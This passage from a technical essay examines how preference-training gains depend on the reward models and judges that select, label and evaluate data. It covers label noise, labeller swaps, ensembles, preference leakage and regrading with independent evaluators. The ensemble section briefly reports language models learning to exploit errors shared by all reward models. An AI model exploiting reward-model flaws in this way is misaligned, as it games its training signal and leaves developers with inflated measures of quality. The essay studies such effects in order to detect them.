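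In another test, Pan and colleagues dropped the rejected responses and trained the model only to reproduce the best ones. On UltraFeedback it reached 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for a version of DPO that kept generating new rejected responses during training. So most of the improvement did not require rejected responses.

These results suggest that a new labeller will do little harm if its chosen responses are about as good, even if its rejected responses are quite different. But the rejected response can matter when it is extreme. Xiao and colleagues gained five points by using a moderately bad response as the rejected one instead of the worst of 200. Pan and colleagues drew their pool from many different models, so its best and worst responses probably differed more than two samples from one model would. They also used a single reward model to define quality throughout, and didn't test a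 different labeller or compare curated with uncurated data.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels at set rates in Anthropic's collection of 160,800 human comparisons and trained reward models on the result, one a DeBERTa model with 86 million parameters and the other a Gemma model with 2 billion. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The DeBERTa model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% flipped and dropped to chance only at 50%.

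The margins shrank much faster. Wu estimates that the average margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, and describes this as a loss of half the reward signal that accuracy does not show. That description overstates the harm to a labeller, which uses only the order of the responses. Suppose one response beats another in 95% of clean comparisons, which corresponds to a margin of 2.9. With 30% random flips it wins 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 68% of them, and the correct Bradley-Terry margin for 68% is 0.75. A reward model that fits the noisy data perfectly will therefore have much smaller margins but the same order. The smaller margins would badly affect a selector with a fixed cut-off.

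Disagreement with the clean reward model is a more useful measure for labelling. The corrupted models preferred a different response on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were flipped, 20% when 30% were flipped and 44% when 50% were flipped. Noise also raised the correlation between scores and length, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random mistakes in one model's training data can therefore become a systematic bias when that model labels data for another.

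Wu also flipped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, in a separate run, only the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. This is compatible with the claim that flips on close pairs do little harm, because Wu reversed every close pair, which consistently trains the reward model to prefer the wrong response. A second labeller with a correlation of 0.6 would reverse a little under half of the closest pairs, leaving them nearly uninformative. The result is therefore a reason to worry about labellers that are wrong in the same way on most close pairs, rather than about disagreement in general.

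None of these results measure the quality of a trained language model. The closest test generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and graded the selections with the clean reward model. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption the selected responses were no better than random ones. The corrupted models' own scores for their selections still rose with the number of responses available. The test used best-of-n selection without training a language model, and the clean reward model was trained on the same dataset as the corrupted ones, so it can't establish how much a DPO model would lose.

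The original labels were noisy too. When Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs from this collection, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu also mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that nobody noticed for months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Direct comparisons of labellers

Three groups have trained the same language model on labels from different scorers. None of them varied the curation as well.

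The largest comparison is in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models. Researchers had five language models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a DPO model on each set of labels. Average scores over 12 benchmarks ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as labeller to 57.3 with GPT-4o.

The scores are close partly because many of the benchmarks test knowledge or mathematics, which preference training hardly changes. In another experiment in *Tulu 3*, an early version of the model scored 55.7 before preference training, and the best DPO variant on UltraFeedback raised it to 57.3. If the comparison of labellers started from the same model, preference training added about 1.6 points in total, and the 0.7-point spread between labellers is a large part of that. On AlpacaEval alone, the five models scored between 18.6% and 21.5%, a spread of about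 1.5 standard errors. Five models would probably differ somewhat even if their labels were equally good.

Meng and colleagues found a much bigger difference, also in 2024. Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM as the labeller raised their DPO-trained Llama model from 40.3% to 48.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The same model scored 26.0% before preference training, so DPO added 14.3 points with PairRM's labels and 22.2 with ArmoRM's. Switching from DPO to SimPO, the new training method that was the paper's subject, added 4.4 points with PairRM's labels, less than the 7.9 points gained by changing the labeller.

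Changing the labeller could change the pairs more here than in *Tulu 3*. PairRM and ArmoRM are very different scorers, and the labeller picked both the chosen and the rejected response from a set of samples. In the *Tulu 3* pipeline, the judge picks the best of four responses, but the rejected response is picked at random from those with lower ratings.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, compared GPT-4o with their own 32-billion-parameter judge, RISE. (This is a different group from the Yu and colleagues who introduced R.I.P.) For each prompt, the labeller ran a knockout tournament among 16 responses from an internal model and picked the two best and the two worst. GPT-4o then graded the trained models on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark:

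| Model | Reported average | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o labels | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE labels | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

The reported averages can't be simple averages of the two parts, because each model's average is lower than both of its part scores. Simple averages would be 7.51, 7.82 and 7.88, and would cut RISE's lead over GPT-4o from 0.20 to 0.07. Without repeated runs, a lead that small doesn't establish that RISE gives better labels. The scores are still decent evidence that RISE's labels aren't much worse, and GPT-4o had the advantage of grading a model trained on its own preferences. However, the two labellers aren't fully independent, since RISE was trained partly on judgments generated by GPT-4o.

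| Experiment | Labellers | Difference between the trained models | Tests whether a curation gain survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | five language-model judges | 0.7 points between best and worst | No |
| Meng and colleagues | PairRM, ArmoRM | 7.9 points | No |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o, RISE | 0.20 on a ten-point scale, or 0.07 recalculated | No |
| Lee and colleagues | ArmoRM, OpenAssistant | 0.2 points on uncurated data and 4.9 on curated data, with DPO | Yes |

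The row for Lee and colleagues illustrates that a new labeller's effect on uncurated data doesn't predict its effect on curated data, so the other three rows can't be used to tell whether gains carry over. A better labeller could also raise the curated and uncurated scores by eight points each and leave the gain unchanged.

### Accuracy and usefulness

A reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts how well it trains a language model, so accuracy alone is a weak basis for choosing a replacement labeller. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the model prefers the response known to be better. *RewardBench*, a collection of such pairs, was the standard test for some time.

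Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link in a simulation. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each took a turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Their measure of success resembles retention:

ratio = (gold score after training on the proxy − gold score at the start) / (gold score after training on the gold model − gold score at the start)

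The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helped predict the outcome, but proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The correlation would probably be weaker among real reward models, because these ten shared a base model and differed mainly in how noisy their labels were.

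According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not necessarily mean a better language model after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the performance of the language models trained on them.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark, suggests that lineage is one of the reasons. It compares reward models' accuracy with their results in best-of-n selection and PPO. Six reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, with training prompts like those used for PPO, scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark. The language models trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4, so a gap of nearly nine points in reward model accuracy made almost no difference after PPO. Other reward models, which had a different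 lineage from the language model or were trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but gave worse results in PPO.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a reward model's accuracy isn't enough. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the language model's current average. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model tends to write, the training signal is weak, and the paper proves that both the reward and the true quality then rise slowly. Accuracy doesn't measure this spread of scores, called reward variance, because it depends only on their order.

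A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still improve a language model more slowly than one that makes mistakes. Suppose a language model writes three responses equally often, and their true qualities are 0, 1 and 2. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which is the right order. Reward model B scores them 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. For the first small step of training, the rise in true quality is proportional to the covariance between the scores and the true quality, which is 50 times as large with B as with A. Multiplying A's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example. In practice, a reward model may separate one language model's responses well and another's badly, so the best reward model can differ from one language model to the next.

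This argument doesn't carry over directly to DPO. Labels use only the order of the scores, so A would label all three pairs correctly and B only two. A is therefore the better labeller for DPO, even though it is the worse reward model for reinforcement learning. Labelling also resembles best-of-n selection more than PPO, because the reward model ranks finished responses and doesn't score the odd text that a language model may start to produce during PPO training. Accuracy should therefore be a better guide to a labeller's usefulness than the PPO results imply, and a difference in lineage should do less harm.

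Even so, a benchmark average can miss what matters for a particular dataset. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was most predictive of best-of-n results when the test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, and most predictive of PPO results when they compared a good response with a middling one. Choosing between two similar samples from one language model is harder than judging most benchmark pairs, so the obvious check is the labeller's accuracy on pairs from the dataset it will label.

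### Moving to another preference dataset

A labeller often has to label data unlike the data it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models do this, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on half of the original labels and used it to relabel the other half. They then trained a larger reward model (8 billion parameters) on the small model's labels. They tested both models on the dataset used for training and on the other two in the same group.

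Le and colleagues conclude that larger models trained on weak labels can look successful on their own dataset yet fail to transfer to others, but their main table supports a weaker conclusion. With ordinary training, the larger model beat its small teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers to another dataset, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the last. On their own dataset, the larger models' accuracy was within 1.0 point, on average, of that of a model of the same size trained on the original labels. On other datasets, it was 6.4 points below that of a model trained on the original labels of that dataset.

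Weak labels explain only a small part of the larger gap. Le and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter models on the original labels and tested them on the other datasets, where they were already 5.2 points behind. For example, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels was 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3 but only 61.0% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where a model trained on that data reached 72.6%. Using labels from the small teacher widened the gap by 1.15 points.

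The researchers added a penalty that keeps the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before this training. This cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the loss from moving between datasets remained. The datasets differ in their prompts, in who or what wrote the responses and in how the annotators judged them, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters most.

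Le and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models and did not train a language model with DPO on the new labels. Their finding means that a replacement labeller may disagree with the original because the two reward models learned from different datasets, even if neither has an odd quirk. If the replacement was not trained on data like the curated set, it may also label that set poorly, which is another reason a gain can shrink.

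### Labelling by several reward models

If one labeller's private errors are the worry, an alternative to replacing it is to combine it with others. For k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k, there are three common ways to combine them:

- mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k
- penalised mean = mean − λ × (variance of r₁, …, r_k)

The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Suppose three reward models score the two answers about the blue sky. They give the plain answer 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and the page with headings 2.4, 0.5 and 0.1, because one of them scores headings very highly. The page has the higher mean, at 1.0 to 0.7, but the plain answer has the higher worst-case score, at 0.6 to 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the plain answer also has the higher penalised mean, by about 0.70 to 0.50. However, under the worst-case rule, a single reward model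 that wrongly gives a good response a low score can make it lose.

The scores first need a common scale, or the model with the largest numbers would dominate. The worst-case and penalised scores also need a common zero. Otherwise, under the worst-case rule, a model whose scores are all low would determine every label. Subtracting each model's average score for the instruction prevents this.

The best-known results are from 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues and added a version with 25% label noise. Worst-case and penalised scores nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, with and without the noise. With PPO, these scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drift prevented it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less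 optimistic. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage of training, and both did better than single reward models. But language models still learned to exploit errors that all the members made.

The worked example gives an idea of how low that ceiling can be. Averaging k reward models divides only the private part of the variance by k. The second row moves the shared bias into quality:

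| Shares of quality, shared bias and private error | 1 reward model | 3 | 5 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 72% | 76% | 78% | 80% |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 78% | 86% | 89% | 100% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the averaged score is higher for the truly better response. When the reward models share a bias, averaging five of them achieves most of the possible improvement, and adding more never raises the share above 80%. The worst-case and penalised scores don't correct the shared bias either, because they adjust only for disagreement between models, and a shared bias produces none.

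Later measurements suggest that judges often share a large part of their errors. For example, averaging the five reward models in Fein and colleagues' 2026 study would preserve their common preference for blunt wrong answers over hedged ones. If judges are equally accurate and their errors correlate at c, averaging k of them reduces noise as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of 0.42 between leading commercial judges, so five of them count as about 1.9 independent ones. One commercial judge and one open-weight judge, with a correlation of only 0.07, also count as about 1.9.

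## Evaluating with a scorer that took no part in building the data

Researchers can check a gain with a new scorer in two ways. They can regrade the trained models' saved responses with another evaluator, or they can rebuild the data with another selector or labeller and train new models on it. Regrading takes much less work than retraining, but the two checks find different problems.

Suppose a labeller and an evaluator both give extra points for headings. The trained model learns to write headings, and its score from the evaluator rises. Regrading with a scorer that gives no extra points for headings would remove that part of the gain. Retraining with a second labeller that also rewards headings would not remove it, as long as the evaluator stayed the same.

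A gain that holds up when a different scorer grades the outputs can still fail to carry over to a different reward model. For example, the labeller may be unusually good at spotting factual mistakes, and the curated data may help only because of that skill. The trained model would really be better, so any competent evaluator would confirm the gain. But the gain would vanish with a weaker labeller, and only retraining with one would reveal this.

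### Preference leakage

Using a different model as evaluator may not be enough if that model is related to the one that built the data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much this matters. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues behind Arena-Hard.) They distinguish three ways in which a data generator and a judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
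- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned the other model or trained on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback instructions. The researchers then trained student models to reproduce each teacher's answers, starting from versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B with no earlier instruction training. Finally, the teachers judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

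The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. Let a be a student's win rate when its own teacher judges, b its win rate when the other student's teacher judges, and m the average of the two. If every comparison has a winner, the published formula simplifies to

leakage score = (a − b) / (4m(1 − m))

When the students are about equally good, m is near one half and the score is a − b. A score of 24% could then mean that a student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other.

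| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The formula uses only the gap between the judges, so it can't identify which judge favours its own student. Gemini could be responsible for most of the leakage in the first two rows. The near-zero scores in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama are both fair, or that they share the same preferences, in which case comparing them would not reveal their bias.

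For the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral, Li and colleagues also varied the relation between generator and judge:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

All these students learned by copying a teacher's text, whereas in preference training the teacher may only choose between responses that another model wrote. The researchers tested this with DPO by having each teacher label pairs of sampled responses, so the teacher was a labeller in the sense used here. The average leakage score fell to 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval). Given the number of test questions, this average has a sampling error of roughly 2 points, so it is probably not zero.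 However, a method that only put a teacher's examples in the prompt, with no training, scored −2.7%, which suggests that scores of a few points can arise by chance.

Using the same model as labeller and evaluator therefore seems to add a few points to a win rate, much less than training on the evaluator's own text does. Many reported gains from curation are also only a few points, so this bias could still matter.

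The judges don't seem to favour their students by recognising them. When asked to identify their own students' responses, they did no better than guessing, while a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students' responses carry traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. Rewriting the responses with one model also makes them more alike, which could lower the score by itself.

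One objection is that a judge may prefer its student for qualities that people also value. A teacher that favours thorough answers, for example, will train a thorough student. The leakage score includes no human ratings, so it can't separate a bias from a sound preference that the other judge lacks. A smaller test in the same paper partly answers this objection. GPT-4 judged pairs that people had already compared, where one response came from a related model such as Vicuna. Its rate of mistakes in the related model's favour was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of mistakes against that model. Calibrating the judge on held-out examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. However, the test had no unrelated judge for comparison, and any judge might overrate these models if their style is generally appealing.

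### The HealthBench regrading

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using a language model to rate each response against a list of criteria. This training judge has a similar role to the labeller because its ratings determine what the model learns. They repeated the training with different judges, and in some runs combined two judges in an ensemble.

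GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with grading criteria. Because GPT-4o-mini had also been a training judge, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, grade the same responses with the same grading prompt.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini (rank) | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash (rank) | Change |
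|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.35 (1) | 35.45 (1) | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 (2) | 32.18 (3) | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 (3) | 30.80 (4) | −3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 (4) | 33.15 (2) | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 (5) | 28.47 (6) | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 (6) | 29.00 (5) | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 (7) | 28.45 (7) | −1.19 |

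Liu and colleagues describe the rankings as similar, which is fair because the first and last places stayed the same and only 3 of the 21 pairs changed order. DeepSeek's model overtook both the Gemini–DeepSeek ensemble and GPT-4o-mini's model, and Qwen's overtook GPT-4o's.

The ranks don't show how much some of the gaps changed. GPT-4o's model dropped only one place, but its lead over Gemini's model shrank from 3.90 points to 0.02. DeepSeek's lead over Gemini grew from 4.17 to 4.70. Anyone choosing between GPT-4o and DeepSeek as a training judge would have seen a near tie with the first evaluator and a clear win for DeepSeek with the second. The 95% intervals for GPT-4o-mini's scores are about one point either way, so sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference of this size.

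The two models trained only with OpenAI judges lost the most, as one would expect if GPT-4o-mini favours models that learned from itself or a close relative. The other three single-judge models lost 1.27 points on average. GPT-4o-mini's model lost 1.8 points more than that, and GPT-4o's lost 3.8 more. But the Gemini–DeepSeek ensemble also lost 2.50 points without any OpenAI judge, so the excess for GPT-4o-mini's model isn't clearly a family effect. The excess for GPT-4o's is harder to dismiss. Oddly, GPT-4o's model lost more than the evaluator's own, the reverse of the order in *Preference Leakage*. Each score comes from a single training run. The researchers could also have tested a third OpenAI judge, since they had trained a model with gpt-oss-120b, but they left it out of the regrading.

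A preference for long answers is unlikely to be the main cause. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek's model averaged 4,260 characters per response, compared with 3,869 for GPT-4o-mini, yet its score hardly fell.

The winning ensemble's result depended little on having GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, even though GPT-4o-mini was one of the ensemble's two judges. Its training ignored responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the ignored responses. One of these was an argument that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be overridden, although the criteria required the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The filter therefore mostly removed responses that only GPT-4o-mini rated highly, which may be why changing the evaluator made little difference.

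The ensemble led the best single-judge model by 2.46 points under GPT-4o-mini and by 2.30 under GLM, so it kept 93% of its lead. This is good evidence that the lead isn't specific to one evaluator, but it doesn't show that an ensemble of two other judges would do as well. The Gemini–DeepSeek ensemble beat every single-judge model under GPT-4o-mini but lost to DeepSeek's model under GLM.

### Leads that held under other judges

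In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of finding good prompts for a language model. Both methods have a judge compare outputs from different prompts. In the original experiment, Llama 3.3 was both the judge during the search and the evaluator afterwards. To check for circularity, the researchers took ten prompts from each method and had four other models regrade the saved outputs against reference answers, from 1 to 5.

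| Evaluator | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, the original | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.09 |

The lead held under all five evaluators, though retention ranged from 50% to 111%. It isn't clear how reliable the smallest lead is, because both scores behind it have a margin of ±0.06 that could mean two things. If the margin is a standard error, the lead is only about one standard error from zero, but if it is a standard deviation over the ten prompts, the lead is more than three standard errors from zero.

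This was an easier test to pass than the HealthBench one. Both methods had optimised against the same judge, Llama, so any quirk in its scoring would probably raise both scores and partly cancel in the difference. The evaluators also had reference answers to compare with, which left less room for their own preferences. And choosing a prompt exploits a judge's weak points less than training a model does.

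*ActReview* is a more demanding case because one model had so many roles. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write peer reviews that tell authors how to fix a paper. GPT-5.4 rewrote the training data, wrote the scoring criteria for reinforcement learning, scored responses during training and judged the final model. The researchers then had Claude, which had taken no part in any of this, and human annotators judge the same 200 cases against three rival systems. These are the trained model's overall win rates, with a tie counting as half a win:

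| Rival | Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbtAct | finding weaknesses | 59.1 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| RbtAct | suggesting revisions | 59.4 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | finding weaknesses | 73.6 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | suggesting revisions | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemini with a fixed output format | finding weaknesses | 60.5 | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini with a fixed output format | suggesting revisions | 54.3 | 55.6 | 54.7 |

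If GPT-5.4 favoured the model it had helped to train, it should give that model higher win rates than the other judges do. Its win rates average 62.6%, slightly below Claude's 63.4% and the annotators' 63.5%. The model's lead over Gemini in suggesting revisions is too small to be certain with 200 cases, but its other five leads are fairly convincing.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't completely rule out coupling on the training side, because GPT-5.4 still produced the data and the rewards. Claude and the annotators confirm that the finished model writes better reviews than its rivals, but testing whether the method would work with another model in GPT-5.4's place would require retraining.

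### An audit too small to decide

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that learn to write stories through DPO, with a judge labelling new pairs throughout training. It compared judges that answer immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes evaluated the resulting models. By its scores, the judges that answered immediately produced the better peak model in seven of eight settings.

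The evaluator also answers immediately, and like all the labellers it is a Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that it shares preferences with the immediate judges, which would inflate those judges' advantage. They didn't test this directly, but they had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. The models trained with immediate judges won 42 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

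The researchers call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which kind of judge is better. With 80 comparisons, only a true win rate of about 66% or more would be likely to show up as a clear difference. But the advantage was probably smaller under the new judge, although that judge came from the same family. The original evaluator's ratings differed by 135 Elo points in one setting and 269 in the other, which correspond to expected win rates of 69% and 82%. The new judge recorded 43% and 63%. Part of this drop is to be expected, because the original evaluator had picked the best version of each model and its favourites would look slightly worse to any other judge, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

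Image generation has the same problem, since developers there also train on a reward model's scores. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a fast image generator using PickScore, a model of users' preferences between images. In the paper's printed examples, an older training method that used the same reward made the generator's images noticeably blurrier than before fine-tuning. A second reward model that is sensitive to sharpness could detect this kind of damage without retraining.

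### Errors that evaluators share

Regrading works only if the new evaluator doesn't make the same mistakes as the old one. Using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee this, because both models may have learned from the same text or from each other's outputs, and most developers don't disclose their training data.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of 0.42 between commercial judges' errors. For comparison, the agreement rates published for *ActReview* can be used to estimate how often two judges would both be wrong without such a correlation. In the comparisons about finding weaknesses, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human choice 81.0% of the time and Claude 81.7%. If we treat the human choice as correct, GPT-5.4 was wrong in 19.0% of cases and Claude in 18.3%. Both would be wrong in about 3.5% of cases if their errors were independent.

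The two models agreed in 86.5% of cases, which is too often for their errors to be independent. Let q be the percentage of cases in which both are wrong. Since their error rates are 19.0% and 18.3%, both are right in 100 − 19.0 − 18.3 + q = 62.7 + q percent of cases. They also agree when they make the same wrong choice, which happens in at most q percent of cases. So 62.7 + 2q must be at least 86.5, and q must be at least 11.9, more than three times what independent errors would give. The correlation between their errors is therefore at least 0.55. For suggested revisions, the same calculation gives at least 0.45.

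Some of these shared errors may be the annotators' mistakes, because both models look wrong whenever the annotators are wrong. The annotators agreed with each other in 93% of cases, so their mistakes probably don't explain all of the shared errors. Difficult cases also raise the correlation between the models' errors. Whatever the cause, Claude's agreement with GPT-5.4 is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent judges would be.

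### What human ratings and answer keys add

Human ratings help because people's mistakes are less likely to come from the same training data. People can also notice faults that nobody thought to ask a judge about. In a separate test of *ActReview*, annotators examined 175 reviews from each system and found that the trained model presented one possible revision as strictly necessary in 17.1% of its reviews, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.1 with a fixed output format. Training the model to recommend revisions probably caused this fault, and an overall win rate would not have revealed it.

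Some faults are visible only across many responses. In one story-writing setting, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the best model trained with an immediate judge had the same opening line. A person reading twenty of these stories would notice the repetition immediately, but an evaluator that reads two at a time cannot penalise it.

Human evaluation is expensive. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 comparisons, and most human checks are far smaller. Wu and colleagues had ten people compare outputs for 20 examples, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's scores. The examples included only pairs that Llama had scored differently, so the check can't reveal differences between outputs that Llama scored equally. People also have their own biases, such as a preference for lists.

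Grading with an answer key doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Liu and colleagues also trained models on science questions and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Averaged over five training runs, the ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, which is not a significant difference. The ensemble therefore had no clear lead on this test, although it had one on HealthBench. The subject and training data also differed, so this isn't evidence that the HealthBench lead is false.

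Answer keys can also help show why a method fails. The prompt-search method scored best on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks with known answers, but on a geometry task it scored 59.8%, compared with 65.0% for the competing method. When two prompts gave different answers to these geometry questions, Llama, the judge used during the search, picked the right one only 59% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked it 87% of the time. With Claude as the judge, the new method scored higher than the competing one. The problem was the judge used during optimisation, and changing the final evaluator would not have fixed it.

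However, an answer key only covers questions with definite answers, and much of preference training is about tone, clarity and helpfulness. A model could improve in those qualities while its scores on such questions stay the same.

### A complete test

A test that separates these explanations would cross two selectors with two labellers and have two evaluators grade every trained model. Call the two lineages A and B, so that selector A, labeller A and evaluator A are related to one another but not to the three B scorers. The same language model would train on each of these datasets:

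| Training data | Selector | Labeller | Models per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated set | none | A or B | 2 |
| Random subset, same size as the curated sets | none | A or B | 2 |
| Curated set | A or B | A or B | 4 |

That makes eight training runs for each random seed, or 40 with five seeds. The second evaluator adds no training, only another 40 sets of grades. Both selectors should keep the same share of the data, such as the top 30%, instead of using a fixed cut-off. Each seed should use a new random subset so that one lucky draw doesn't decide the comparison. For a method that rewrites instructions instead of discarding them, the control would rewrite a random selection of the same size.

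Each of the four curated sets has two gains over the uncurated data, one per evaluator, for eight in total. Subtracting the random subset's score instead of the uncurated data's gives eight more gains, which show whether the selector's choices matter or only the amount of data.

Each gain needs a confidence interval. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a gain averaged over five seeds has a standard error of √(2/5) = 0.63 and a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points. With three seeds the interval is about ±2.3. More seeds don't reduce the error from a limited set of test questions, so the calculation should resample the questions as well as the seeds.

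Here is an invented set of results for the gain over uncurated data, in percentage points:

| Selector | Labeller | Gain under evaluator A | Gain under evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7 | 5 |
| A | B | 2 | 4 |
| B | A | 6 | 4 |
| B | B | 1 | 3 |

A main effect is the average difference that a scorer makes across all combinations. Gains average 5.5 points with labeller A and 2.5 with labeller B, so the main effect of the labeller is 3 points. Labeller A leads under both evaluators, which suggests that its labels make curation more useful. Selector A has a main effect of 1 point.

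A matched-scorer advantage is the extra gain when two scorers come from the same lineage. The gains are 7, 6, 4 and 3 when the labeller and the evaluator match, averaging 5, and 5, 4, 2 and 1 when they don't, averaging 3, so the advantage is 2 points. Selector A's lead is exactly 1 point under both evaluators, so the advantage doesn't come from evaluator A exaggerating every difference.

The usual partial tests would each give a different impression of these results:

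| What changes from A to B | Gain before | Gain after | What causes the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 7 | 5 | loss of the matched advantage (2) |
| Selector only | 7 | 6 | weaker selector (1) |
| Labeller only | 7 | 2 | weaker labeller (3) and loss of the matched advantage (2) |
| All three | 7 | 3 | weaker selector (1) and weaker labeller (3) |

When only the labeller changes, retention falls to 29%. Most of that drop comes from B being a worse labeller, but it makes the gain look almost entirely dependent on A. Changing all three scorers leaves the matched advantage in place, because labeller B and evaluator B also match each other.

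The matched advantage should also be easier to measure than the main effects. It compares two evaluators' grades of the same trained models, so much of the variation between training runs cancels out. Comparing labellers means comparing models from different runs, so that variation remains.

Even this design can't detect a bias that all the scorers share, because such a bias would raise the gain in every cell of the table. A third column of grades from human raters or an answer key would help expose it and require no further training.
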